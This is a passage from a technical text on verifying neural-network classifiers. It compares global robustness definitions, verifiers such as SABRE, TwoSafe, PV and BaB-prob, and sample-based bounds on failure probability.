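Robustness has no fixed rule of this kind, because the right label differs from place to place. The obvious global version requires that any two close inputs get the same label. Write F(x) for the label of x. The requirement is

F(x) = F(x′) for all x, x′ in X with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

Suppose X is a box, and take any two inputs a and b in it. Choose a whole number k that is at least ‖a − b‖/ε, and place points along the straight line from a to b:

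xᵢ = a + (i/k)(b − a), for i = 0, 1, …, k.

The line from a to b stays inside the box, so every xᵢ is in X. Neighbouring points are ‖a − b‖/k apart, which is at most ε, so they must have the same label. Therefore F(a) = F(x₁) = F(x₂) = … = F(b). Since a and b could be any two inputs, the classifier gives every input in X the same label.

With ε = 8/255, a chain that fades a 3 into a 7 needs at most 32 steps, because any two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most 1 apart in the L∞ norm. The chain still exists if pixel values are rounded to 256 levels, because each step can change a pixel by up to eight levels.

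The same conclusion holds on any connected domain, though the chain may not follow a straight line. It fails only if the domain splits into pieces more than ε apart, since each piece can then have its own label. Some fairness verifiers rely on this by splitting the inputs by categories such as gender and comparing only inputs within the same part. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* criticizes this approach because the label may then depend only on the categories, not on the continuous inputs.

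The argument is not specific to neural networks. A person sorting images into 3s and 7s would also violate the requirement, so the requirement has to change.

### Four weaker requirements

Every repair has to break the chain somewhere. A very small classifier shows how the repairs differ. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example. The classifier has one input x and two labels, A with score x and B with score 0, so it answers A when x is positive and B when x is negative. Let ε be 1.5.

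**Bound the change in the scores.** This is the limit on output changes from the first section, which Katz and colleagues proposed in 2017 for the score f_ℓ(x) of every label ℓ:

|f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x′)| < δ for every label ℓ and all x, x′ in X with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

Each step of the chain may now change the scores slightly, and many steps can add up to a different label. The property no longer directly guarantees anything about labels. If the top score at x leads every other by at least 2δ, the label is the same throughout the ball around x, because the lead shrinks by less than 2δ. With a smaller lead, the label may change. The value of δ is informative only in comparison with typical leads, because dividing all the scores by 1,000 also divides δ by 1,000 without changing any label.

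**Require stability only above a confidence threshold.** Classifiers commonly turn scores into confidences with the softmax function, which gives label i the value

e^(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ(x)).

These values are positive and add up to 1. Let conf(x) be the largest of them. The 2024 definition in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* is

if conf(x) > κ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then F(x) = F(x′).

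A chain from one label to another must now pass through low-confidence inputs. Athavale and colleagues consider this version still too strict for systems that refer uncertain cases to a person. Suppose a small change to a picture of a dog turns "dog, 95%" into "cat, 60%". The change does no harm if the system rejects every answer below 80%. Their symmetric version therefore also requires conf(x′) > κ before it compares the labels. At κ = 0.75, the small classifier satisfies the symmetric version but not the original. Its confidence exceeds 0.75 only when x is above 1.1 or below −1.1, so confident As and confident Bs are at least 2.2 apart and the symmetric version holds. The original version fails because x = 1.2 is a confident A, while x′ = −0.2 is an unconfident B only 1.4 away.

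In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) measure confidence as the gap between the highest class score and the next highest, without applying the softmax. They look for the smallest confidence threshold above which no permitted change to an input changes its label, rather than fixing a threshold in advance. Their definition also permits changes not described by a norm ball, such as rotating an image or blacking out part of it.

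All of these versions guarantee nothing below the confidence threshold. A network that never reaches the threshold satisfies them even if it isn't robust anywhere, and dividing the scores by a large enough constant brings any network on a bounded domain below the threshold. A high threshold can also leave the claim with little content in practice. The 2024 work tested whether a change of ethnicity could change a confident prediction by a small network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending. The verifier found counterexamples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99, and proved the claim at 0.999 after almost three hours.

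**Let the classifier abstain.** Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an output ⊥ that means "no answer" and require

F(x) = F(x′), or F(x) = ⊥, or F(x′) = ⊥, for all x, x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

The classifier must then abstain in a band at least ε wide between any two regions with different labels. A classifier that always abstains also meets this requirement, so the guarantee is of little use without a measure of how often the classifier answers correctly on real inputs. Leino and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits that answered correctly on 63% of test images when each answer had to hold within an L2 radius of 1.58.

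**Bound the Lipschitz constant.** A function has Lipschitz constant at most K if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all x, x′ in X.

A global Lipschitz bound with constant K limits how steep the function can be anywhere. It implies Katz and colleagues' condition for every ε, with δ slightly above Kε. It is less flexible because the steepest point in the domain determines K, even if no real input comes near it.

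| Requirement, with ε = 1.5 | When the small classifier meets it |
|---|---|
| Equal labels for all close pairs | Never |
| Change in scores below δ | δ above 1.5 |
| Stable if one input has confidence above κ | κ at least about 0.82 |
| Stable if both inputs have confidence above κ | κ at least about 0.68 |
| Abstaining allowed | After it abstains from −0.75 to 0.75 |
| Lipschitz constant at most K | K at least 1 |

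### Networks that meet the requirement by construction

Leino and colleagues use Lipschitz bounds to build a network that abstains in the right places, so no verifier has to search for violations afterwards. Let Kᵢ bound the steepness of score i, and let j be the label with the highest score at x. The modified network abstains if, for some other label i,

fᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)r ≥ fⱼ(x).

Within distance r of x, the score of j can fall by at most Kⱼr and the score of i can rise by at most Kᵢr. If the network doesn't abstain, no other label can score higher than j within that distance.

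Setting r = ε/2 makes the network globally robust at distance ε. Suppose two inputs at most ε apart had different labels and the network abstained on neither. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so the original classifier would have to give it both labels, which is impossible.

To find K, Leino and colleagues multiply the spectral norms of the layers. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, and a ReLU never stretches one. The product is quick to compute but often overestimates the steepest slope. For the tent network from the first section, the product is √3 × 2,000,000√6, or about 8.5 million, while the steepest slope is 2 million. Ordinary training produces networks whose global bounds are too large to be useful. Because the modified network loses accuracy whenever it abstains, training it also reduces the steepness. Leino and colleagues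 trained a network for TinyImageNet this way in hours.

They also prove that a global bound can certify as many points as separate bounds around each point. If local Lipschitz bounds certify a finite set of points, some other function classifies those points the same way and certifies them all with one global Lipschitz constant. The theorem doesn't show that training will find this function, or that the product of spectral norms will be close to the function's true Lipschitz constant.

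With a Lipschitz bound, a finite list of checks can also prove a property over a whole interval. Without one, no such list could rule out the tent, because it could be arbitrarily narrow. In one dimension, if K is at most 10 and f is at least 1 at six points spaced 0.2 apart from 0 to 1, then every point in the interval is within 0.1 of a checked point. Between the two, f can fall by at most 1, so f ≥ 0 holds throughout the interval. With hundreds of dimensions, the number of points needed is again too large to check.

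### Checking two runs at once

All four requirements still compare two unknown inputs, so they are hyperproperties, and a counterexample to any of them is a pair.

Self-composition is the standard way to check a property of two runs with a tool built for single runs. It places two copies of the network side by side, with the same weights and no connections between them. The combined network takes the pair (x, x′) and returns (f(x), f(x′)), so a claim about two runs of f becomes a claim about one run of the combined network. The condition that x and x′ are close in the L∞ norm is a set of linear inequalities, which many verifiers accept directly.

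Other verifiers accept only a box of inputs and a single output that must not be negative. For these, *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* adds a small hand-built network at each end of the network being verified. The one at the input takes a point x and a shift t, with each coordinate of t between −ε and ε, and outputs x and x + t, moving x + t back to the edge of the domain if it falls outside. The one at the output computes δ minus the largest difference between the two points' scores. Both need only sums, maxima and minima, which ReLUs can compute exactly, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

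Self-composition makes verification much harder because it doubles the number of ReLUs. For a network with 300 ReLUs, the possible on/off combinations rise from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰. The larger domain adds to the difficulty because few neurons stay always on or always off across a large region, whereas many do within a small ball. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could check local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons but global robustness only for a few dozen.

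Checking a confidence threshold involves the softmax, which isn't piecewise linear. The 2024 verifier approximated it, with an error that can reach about a third when there are five labels. To prove a claim for inputs with confidence above 0.9, it might have to prove the claim for inputs with confidence above roughly 0.57, where it may be false. Athavale and colleagues avoid approximating the confidence itself. If conf(x) > κ, the top score must lead every other score by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)), which is about 2.2 for κ = 0.9. Their tool, TwoSafe, checks every pair with such leads. Some of these pairs are below the confidence threshold, so TwoSafe can raise false alarms but can't miss a violation.

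### Tracking the difference between the copies

Two copies bounded separately give poor results, because the verifier forgets that their inputs were close. The two-neuron network from the previous section shows how much this costs:

f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The claim is that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ 0.25 whenever each coordinate changes by at most 0.1.

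Interval arithmetic puts each copy's output between −1.5 and 2.5, which gives an upper bound of 4 on the difference between the outputs. Even the exact output range, from 0.5 to 2.5, only lowers that bound to 2.

RaVeN, an earlier verifier that Fukuda and colleagues build on, also carries bounds on the difference between the copies from layer to layer. Let Δ = z − z′ be the difference between the two copies of a neuron before the ReLU. In a linear layer, the differences go through the same weights as the inputs, and the constants cancel. In the example, Δ lies between −0.2 and 0.2 for both neurons. After the ReLU, the difference always lies between 0 and Δ, because a ReLU can shrink a difference but can't enlarge or reverse it. If Δ ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, two straight lines enclose the possibilities:

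l(u − Δ)/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′) ≤ u(Δ − l)/(u − l).

For l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, this puts the ReLU difference within 0.1 of Δ/2. Adding the two neurons cancels the x₂ terms and gives |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ 0.3. This bound is much tighter than 4 but still slightly too loose to prove the claim.

Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, continues with branch and bound. It splits on whether Δ is positive or negative, rather than on whether a neuron is on or off. If Δ is positive, the ReLU difference lies between 0 and Δ, and if Δ is negative, it lies between Δ and 0. Splitting on both neurons in the example gives four cases, and in each |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most 0.2. This proves the claim, and 0.2 is also the true maximum.

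Unlike an on/off split, a split on the sign of Δ doesn't make anything exactly linear. It still leaves a range between 0 and Δ, so SABRE may run out of splits without proving a true claim. SABRE chooses which difference to split by estimating how much each split would tighten the final bound. On the aircraft networks, this rule solved 67 problems that RaVeN had left open, while choosing at random solved 44.

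A verifier that splits the input domain must keep pairs of close inputs together. TwoSafe represents each pair as a shared centre plus two separate offsets of at most ε/2, and splits the range of the centre or of an offset. Because the two inputs share a centre, a split never separates them.

For a low-dimensional domain, a grid of boxes can replace the second copy. If a score stays between L and U throughout a box, the scores of any two inputs in that box differ by at most U − L. MathWorks applies this to the ACAS Xu domain and proposes 32 overlapping grids, shifted by half a box, to catch pairs that straddle a border. The published code shifts them by a whole box instead, so the extra grids only repeat boxes from the first. A single grid still gives a weaker result. If no score varies by more than δ within a box, the scores of two inputs in touching boxes differ by at most 2δ, because the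 boxes share a point. But δ came out at about 206,000, which is too loose to be useful when a requirement on the same networks has a score threshold of 1,500.

### Network sizes, solved problems and times

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems. In each, SABRE had to determine whether one score can change by more than δ between close inputs. SABRE runs RaVeN first and splits only if RaVeN fails.

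| Network | Neurons | Problems | Time limit | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 7 minutes | 42 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 10 minutes | 31 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 10 minutes | 23 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 4,862 | 158 | 30–120 minutes | 10 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 30–120 minutes | 9 | 33 |

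Together they solved 319 problems, or 39%. On average, SABRE used about a fifth of the time limit on the extra ACAS Xu problems and about two thirds on those for the convolutional digit network.

Splitting on differences was usually better than splitting on individual neurons, which solved only 9 or 12 additional problems on ACAS Xu, depending on how the tool chose the neuron. On the small photographs, however, splitting on individual neurons solved 28 or 31 additional problems, compared with SABRE's 23. SABRE's disadvantage came from the smallest ε, 1/256, where the differences are already narrow and splitting them gains little. At 3/256, it solved twice as many problems as the alternatives.

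The image results are global only in a limited sense. Fukuda and colleagues define the domain X for each image problem as a box around one seed image, with a radius of at most 12/256. Both images in a pair can vary within the box, which makes the claim harder to prove than local robustness, but the box is a tiny part of the image space, at most about 10⁻⁸⁰⁶ of it for the digits. Verifying a network with 9,518 neurons over such a box therefore doesn't show that a network of that size can be verified over all possible images.

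Athavale and colleagues use larger domains. One of their networks has 500 ReLUs and recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor readings. Its domain includes every combination of normalised readings. With ε = 0.001 and a confidence threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe proved the original, one-sided version of the claim in 1.4 seconds. With ε = 0.01 and the same threshold, it found a counterexample even to the symmetric version, but it proved that version in 11 seconds with a threshold of 0.9.

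An ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs was much harder to verify. At ε = 0.001, the one-sided claim took 182 seconds for a threshold of 0.99 and almost two hours for 0.7, and the tool timed out at 0.6. These runs covered only the region of distant, slow intruders, which is one five-thousandth of the whole domain. The activity network has 561 inputs to the ACAS Xu network's five, yet its proof took only seconds. Depth and training probably explain much of the difference. The ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers, and the activity network's training used L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero and also helps in other verification problems.

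Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, covers all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. It encodes both copies of the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, used here to record whether each neuron is on or off. The solver looks for the largest lead that a perturbation can overturn. VHAGaR speeds up this search by linking the copies. For example, if a perturbation only darkens pixels, a first-layer neuron with positive weights can't have a higher value in the second copy than in the first. VHAGaR also runs an attack first to give the solver a good starting point. These two additions made it about 79 times faster.

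The solver keeps an upper and a lower bound on the threshold, so it gives a usable answer even if it runs out of time. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen express the bounds as a percentage of the largest lead the network can produce on any image. For a digit classifier with 2,077 neurons and pixel changes of up to 0.05, the bounds met at 25% after about five minutes, averaged over pairs of labels. For a smaller classifier with 550 neurons, the bounds were still at 23% and 44% after three hours.

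### Does it matter that the claim covers noise?

A global claim about images mostly covers inputs that look like static, and a natural objection is that it doesn't matter whether a digit classifier changes its label on those inputs.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen reply that the set of all inputs over-approximates the set of meaningful ones. If no input in X violates the property, no real digit does either, however "real digit" is defined. Restricting the claim to meaningful images would require a formal description of them, which is generally unavailable, though generative models can approximate one.

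The reply holds for proofs but not for counterexamples. A pair of static images with different labels disproves the global claim but leaves the question about digits open. The reply also doesn't establish how much of the guarantee remains once the threshold is high enough to accommodate the static, which we can check directly using the VHAGaR experiments.

One experiment rotated images by 10 degrees. For the 2,077-neuron classifier, the verifier put the threshold at 79% of the largest possible lead, again averaged over pairs of labels. The most confidently classified image in a dataset of 70,000 digits reached only 42%, so the guarantee holds but applies to none of them. Among the dataset images whose classification the rotation changed from one given label to another, the largest lead was about 15%. The worst cases that set the global threshold are therefore unlike any image in the dataset.

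Other perturbations give a more useful result. For brightening by up to 0.1, the threshold for the same classifier was between 9% and 13%, well within the range that real digits reach. Whether the over-approximation is too loose to be useful depends on the network and the perturbation. Comparing the threshold with the leads on real data is a simple way to check.

An abstaining classifier can abstain on static and still label recognisable digits. Leino and colleagues hope training will produce this behaviour. The global requirement still covers the static, but the classifier can meet it there by abstaining, without withholding any answer a user would want.

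The objection is weak for ACAS Xu because nearly every combination of distance, angles and speeds in the operating domain describes an encounter that could happen, so a counterexample anywhere deserves attention. Domains like this, with few inputs that all have a physical meaning, are also the ones verifiers can cover most completely.

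## Computing failure probability when the distribution is written down

A distributional claim does not always call for statistics. If its distribution D is a formula, such as a uniform distribution on a box or a Gaussian with a stated mean and covariance, the failure probability is an integral:

P[f(x) < 0] = ∫ p(x) dx, taken over all x with f(x) < 0,

where p is the density of D. A verifier can prove upper and lower bounds on this number without drawing any samples.

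### Adding up the probabilities of boxes

Boetius and colleagues compute such bounds with an algorithm called PV. It keeps a list of boxes, starting with one box that covers the whole input space. At each step it takes the boxes with the largest probability and bounds f on each, using the linear bounds from CROWN. If the lower bound is at least zero, the whole box is safe. If the upper bound is negative, the box is unsafe, meaning every input in it fails. Otherwise, PV splits the box in two and puts both halves back on the list. The failure probability is at least the total probability of the unsafe boxes and at most 1 minus the total probability of the safe ones.

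An ordinary verifier would stop at the first unsafe box. PV has to carry on until it knows how much probability the failures have.

Here are three refinement steps for the tent network from the first section, with D uniform on [0, 1].

| Step | Safe | Undecided | Bounds on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | [0, 1] | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | [0, 0.5], [0.75, 1] | [0.5, 0.75] | 0 to 0.25 |
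| 3 | [0, 0.625], [0.75, 1] | [0.625, 0.75] | 0 to 0.125 |

Linear bounds, unlike interval arithmetic, prove [0.75, 1] safe. Three halvings are enough to prove the claim with p = 0.2, and ten would prove it with p = 0.001. The lower bound stays at zero until the 21st halving, when a box first fits inside the failure interval and the failure probability is shown to be between 0.48 and 1.43 millionths. After 28 halvings it is between 0.995 and 1.002 millionths, and the verifier has bounded f on only 77 boxes. A million random samples would have a 37% chance of missing the failure interval.

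The true failure probability is exactly one in a million, so the claim with p = 0.000001 is true, but PV would never prove it because the upper bound approaches 0.000001 without reaching it. Boetius and colleagues prove that PV is sound, and that it is complete except for ties of this kind and networks whose output is exactly zero with positive probability. Changing the threshold by an arbitrarily small amount removes a tie. Completeness also requires that PV never permanently stop cutting any input's range. The best rule in practice for choosing which input to cut doesn't guarantee this, but alternating it with cuts along the longest side does, and is about as fast.

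The method works for any D that gives the probability of a box in closed form. For independent Gaussian inputs with means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, the box with sides from aᵢ to bᵢ has probability

Πᵢ [Φ((bᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ) − Φ((aᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)].

A different D can change the probability of each box but not whether the box is safe. If the tent's input is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the box left undecided after step 3 has probability 0.099 instead of 0.125. For correlated Gaussian inputs, PV starts with independent ones and adds a linear layer at the front of the network to correlate them.

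PV can also check claims that combine several probabilities. Demographic parity, a fairness criterion, requires the acceptance rate for a disadvantaged group to be at least a set fraction, often 80%, of the rate for an advantaged group. Suppose PV bounds the first rate between 0.30 and 0.32 and the second between 0.35 and 0.37. The ratio is then at least 0.30/0.37, or about 0.81, which proves that the network meets the 80% requirement.

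PV doesn't account for rounding errors in the probabilities, though Boetius and colleagues note that an extension could.

### Why counting is harder than finding

If D gives equal probability to finitely many inputs, the failure probability is the number of counterexamples divided by the number of inputs, so computing it exactly means counting the counterexamples. The complexity class #P consists of the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many solutions exist instead of whether one exists. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in #P. Boetius and colleagues cite a proof by Marzari and others that counting a network's counterexamples is #P-complete, which makes probabilistic verification #P-hard.

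The 3-SAT translation from the second section shows where the difficulty comes from. It gave each clause a neuron that outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Let D set each of the n variables to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, and let f be the sum of the clause neurons minus 0.5. Then f is negative exactly when every clause is true, so

number of satisfying assignments = 2ⁿ × failure probability.

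Anyone who could compute the failure probability exactly could count the satisfying assignments.

Counting solutions is at least as hard as determining whether one exists, because a count above zero shows that one does. Counting can also be hard when finding a solution is trivial. For example, setting every variable to true satisfies any formula whose clauses all have the form "a or b", with no "not", so finding a counterexample to the corresponding network claim takes no search. But Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas is #P-complete.

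Like the NP-completeness theorem, this is a worst-case result. It is also about computing exact values, and many claims don't need an exact value, since PV can stop as soon as both its bounds are on the same side of the threshold.

### How far the tools reach

Boetius and colleagues tested PV on an old desktop computer without a graphics processor. On fairness problems with two or three inputs and networks of one or two hidden neurons, its median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for an earlier tool, FairSquare. On a robustness study of the ACAS Xu networks, PV took 21 seconds on average, while the previous tool had needed 33 minutes on faster hardware. They also built a harder benchmark from income data, with up to eight inputs, and PV solved seven of its eight instances within an hour.

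Those times are for deciding whether a probability is above or below a threshold. Computing tight bounds on the probability itself can take much longer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use random samples to find better places to cut the input space. They run the network on the samples, keep mostly those whose outputs lie near the edge of the safe region, and fit a regression tree, which divides the input space into boxes along the apparent boundary. CROWN then checks each box. The samples only suggest where to cut, so an unlucky sample can slow the method down but can't make a bound false.

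A branch-and-bound method was tested on one safety property of nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs. The gap between the upper and lower bounds on the failure probability was 0.015 to 0.076, after 47 to 386 seconds. For one network, the bounds prove a failure probability between 0.8% and 7.6%. For another, they prove only that it is at most 1.5%, which is compatible with no failures. The method stops once no undecided box has a probability above 0.00001, so even the smallest gap consists of more than 1,500 undecided boxes. A basic version of branch and bound, which always halves the longest side, timed out after two hours on all nine networks.

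The bounds get much looser with more inputs. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and 100 hidden neurons, Li and colleagues stopped at boxes of probability 0.001, which left gaps of 0.08 to 0.65 between the bounds. They acknowledge that their method still suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case.

Images have too many inputs for this approach. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neurons instead, as verifiers do for pointwise claims. Each branch fixes some neurons as on or off, and linear bounds turn these conditions into linear inequalities on the input. The probability of a branch then lies between the probabilities of two regions defined by such inequalities. Summing these lower and upper bounds over all branches gives bounds on the failure probability.

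The BaB-prob experiments cover many more inputs than the others, but the distribution is narrow, consisting of slight Gaussian noise around a single input. For image classifiers, the claim is that the correct label scores higher than one randomly chosen rival with probability at least 95%. The table gives the share of problems solved within two minutes by the better of two versions of BaB-prob.

| Problem | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob |
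|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| Digits, six hidden layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Cutting boxes works better with five inputs, and splitting neurons works better with 30 or more. Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is sound and complete for ReLU networks if it computes each branch's probability exactly. That is slow for a Gaussian in many dimensions, so in the experiments they estimated each probability from 100,000 samples, which means the results are not proofs. They report a confidence above 99.99% for over 99.5% of the solved problems. This confidence is approximate, because their formula uses estimated probabilities in place of the true ones and doesn't account for the algorithm checking its bounds repeatedly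 until they settle the claim.

A more ambitious goal is to bound the whole distribution of the output, F(y) = P[f(x) ≤ y] for every y, which would settle the claim for every output threshold at once. In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) integrate a polynomial density exactly on each of the finitely many regions where a ReLU network is linear. The tent has four such regions on [0, 1], and f is negative on half of each of the two short ones in the middle, which gives a probability of 0.000001. For other densities and activation functions, they integrate upper and lower approximations.

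The number of linear regions limits the method to small problems. It can grow as fast as the layer width raised to the number of inputs times the number of layers, which for three inputs and three layers of 12 neurons is 12⁹, or about 5 billion. The experiments used small networks with one to three random inputs, and the average distance between the upper and lower bounds ranged from 0.0001 to 0.076. Estimates from 100 million random samples often fell outside the bounds. In one set of tests, this happened at an average of 1,093 of the 8,000 values of y checked. These estimates weren't necessarily far off, because sampling error with that many samples is around 0.00005 at most, and the bounds are narrower than that in places.

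### A generative model as the distribution

A proof under a written-down D is only as relevant as D. If the tent's inputs are uniform on [0.7, 0.700002] instead of [0, 1], the failure probability rises from one in a million to one half. An engineer who trusts only the mean and covariance of D could demand a bound that holds for every distribution sharing them. But for handwritten digits or street scenes, even a rough formula for the distribution is hard to find.

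Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, use a generative model instead. This is a network G that turns random noise z into realistic images. The noise has a simple known distribution, usually Gaussian. Connecting G's output to the classifier C produces one larger network whose input distribution is a formula, much as PV does with its extra linear layer for correlated inputs. With a generator G_c for each digit c, their first requirement is

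P[C(G_c(z)) = c] ≥ 1 − δ.

A stronger version is a nested claim with its balls in the space of noise:

P[C(G_c(z′)) = c for all z′ with ‖z − z′‖ ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

Small changes to the noise usually produce a slightly different drawing of the digit, so these balls include handwriting variations that a ball of pixel changes would not.

A sound verifier could in principle prove either claim, but the noise typically has dozens of dimensions or more, too many for cutting boxes to work well. Fijalkow and Gupta estimated the first probability by sampling. They considered the second infeasible to compute because checking one ball took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes. At a minute each, 10,000 balls would take about a week. They searched for violations instead, and in less than a minute found pairs of nearby noise vectors with different labels.

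The computed failure probability depends on the generator. One classifier was 99.79% accurate on the usual test images. Its failure probability was 1.11% on digits from one generator and 7.18% on digits from another, whose training data also included rotated, sheared and shifted digits. The generator also causes some failures. When five people examined 100 generated digits, four of the images were unrecognisable or got the wrong label from at least one person, so a failure on such an image may not be a classifier error.

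In another test, Fijalkow and Gupta trained two generators on separate halves of a larger digit collection, and the two gave similar results for every classifier. This suggests the particular training images matter little. The agreement is weaker evidence that the generators match real handwriting, because both halves came from the same collection, so both generators could miss the same unusual digits.

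Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, do obtain proofs with a generator, but of a pointwise claim. Their generator takes a clean image x and a short list of numbers z, and returns the same image with, for example, more fog. It learns this from pairs of clean and altered images. The specification is that the classifier gives the correct label to every image in

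{G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ},

where μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation that the generator has learned for x.

The main technical difficulty is that image generators usually end in sigmoids, smooth S-shaped functions that on/off splitting can't make linear. Wu and colleagues first enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines and run a verifier. If it reports a counterexample, they check whether its values fit the real sigmoids. If the values don't fit, the counterexample comes from the approximation, so they exclude it by adding a bound made of two line segments and run the verifier again. Every approximation still contains the true curve, so a proof at any stage is valid. The table gives the number of images, out of 100 correctly classified, for which they proved the claim.

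| Images and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These proofs cover only a small part of what the generator can produce. Since z is measured in standard deviations, δ = 0.1 allows changes of a tenth of a standard deviation. A standard Gaussian variable falls within that distance of zero only 8% of the time, and the share is smaller if z has several entries. Proving the claim for 84 foggy images therefore doesn't show that the classifier handles 84% of fog.

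The proofs also apply only to generated images. Wu and colleagues use an earlier theorem to connect these to real ones. If the generator's training error is low enough, then with high probability each real foggy image lies within some distance β of an image that the generator produces from a z of length at most α. A proof covers the real image only if α is no larger than δ and the classifier's label also stays the same within β of the generated image. Wu and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on the generator's quality, and suggest inspecting counterexamples to find out whether the classifier or the generator is at fault, but a successful proof leaves no counterexamples to inspect. Finding out how often real fog falls outside the generator's range requires collecting real foggy photographs and comparing them with what the generator can produce, which gives an estimate with a confidence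 interval.

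## Testing a claim about a distribution known only from samples

When no formula describes the distribution D, testers draw inputs from the real process, run the network on them and count the failures. This can give strong evidence for a distributional claim but can't prove it.

### Why samples leave room for error

If a network fails on at least one input but never fails under a distribution D, we can construct a second distribution D′ that draws from D with probability 1 − p and from the failure set otherwise. The network fails with probability p under D′. But with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, all n samples from D′ are drawn from D, and they then cannot be distinguished from n samples of D itself.

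Suppose a test accepts the network with probability a when the n samples come from D. It then accepts with probability at least a(1 − p)ⁿ when they come from D′. If a is above zero, so is this bound for every finite n, so a test that never accepts a false claim can never accept the true one either.

For the tent network from the first section, let D be uniform on [0, 0.5], and let D′ be D with 0.001 of the probability moved to the failure interval near 0.7. The claim "the failure probability is at most 0.0005" is true under D and false under D′. A sample of 1,000 inputs from D′ has a 37% chance of containing none from the failure interval, in which case it can't be told apart from a sample from D. With 10,000 inputs, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. Knowing the network's weights doesn't help, because the tester can use them to compute the failure interval exactly but not to find how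 often real inputs land in it.

If no input fails, D′ can't exist and the argument doesn't apply, so a proved global claim needs no sampling. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, uses both proofs and samples as evidence. It assigns probability 1 to a property proved for every possible run, and otherwise can estimate a probability from independent simulated runs.

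### The zero-failure rule

Since certainty is out of reach, the tester chooses an acceptable chance α of passing a network that should fail. The simplest test draws n inputs and accepts only if none of them fails. A network with failure probability p or more passes with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives

n = ln(1/α) / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln(1/α)/p.

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/p clean samples. That is 3 million for a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and 3 billion for 10⁻⁹. Raising the confidence requires far fewer extra samples than lowering p. Going from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the sample size by 2.3, while dividing p by 1,000 multiplies it by 1,000.

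Among tests that always pass a network with no failures, none can improve on this rule using the same samples. By the argument above, any such test passes the bad case with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ, and the zero-failure test achieves this minimum.

The rule can also reject good networks, though. With 3 million samples, a network whose true failure probability is half of 10⁻⁶ passes only 22% of the time, and one at a tenth of 10⁻⁶ passes 74% of the time. A tester who wants acceptable networks to pass reliably has to draw more samples and allow a few failures.

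p describes the inputs, and α describes the testing procedure. For the same number of samples, a larger p allows a smaller α. For example, 3 million samples with no violations support a bound of 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ at 99%, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ at 99.9%.

Testing at 95% confidence means that a network which violates the claim has at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that a network which passes has a 95% chance of meeting the claim, because that chance also depends on how many of the submitted networks meet it. Suppose the claim is that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁶, and developers submit 1,000 networks, of which 990 have a failure probability just above 10⁻⁶ and 10 have one of 10⁻⁸. About 50 of the 990 pass, along with nearly all of the 10, so about five out of six networks that pass violate the claim.

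### Bounds when some samples fail

If k of the n samples fail, the Clopper–Pearson bound takes the largest failure probability q that would still produce k or fewer failures with probability at least α. It solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) qʲ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α,

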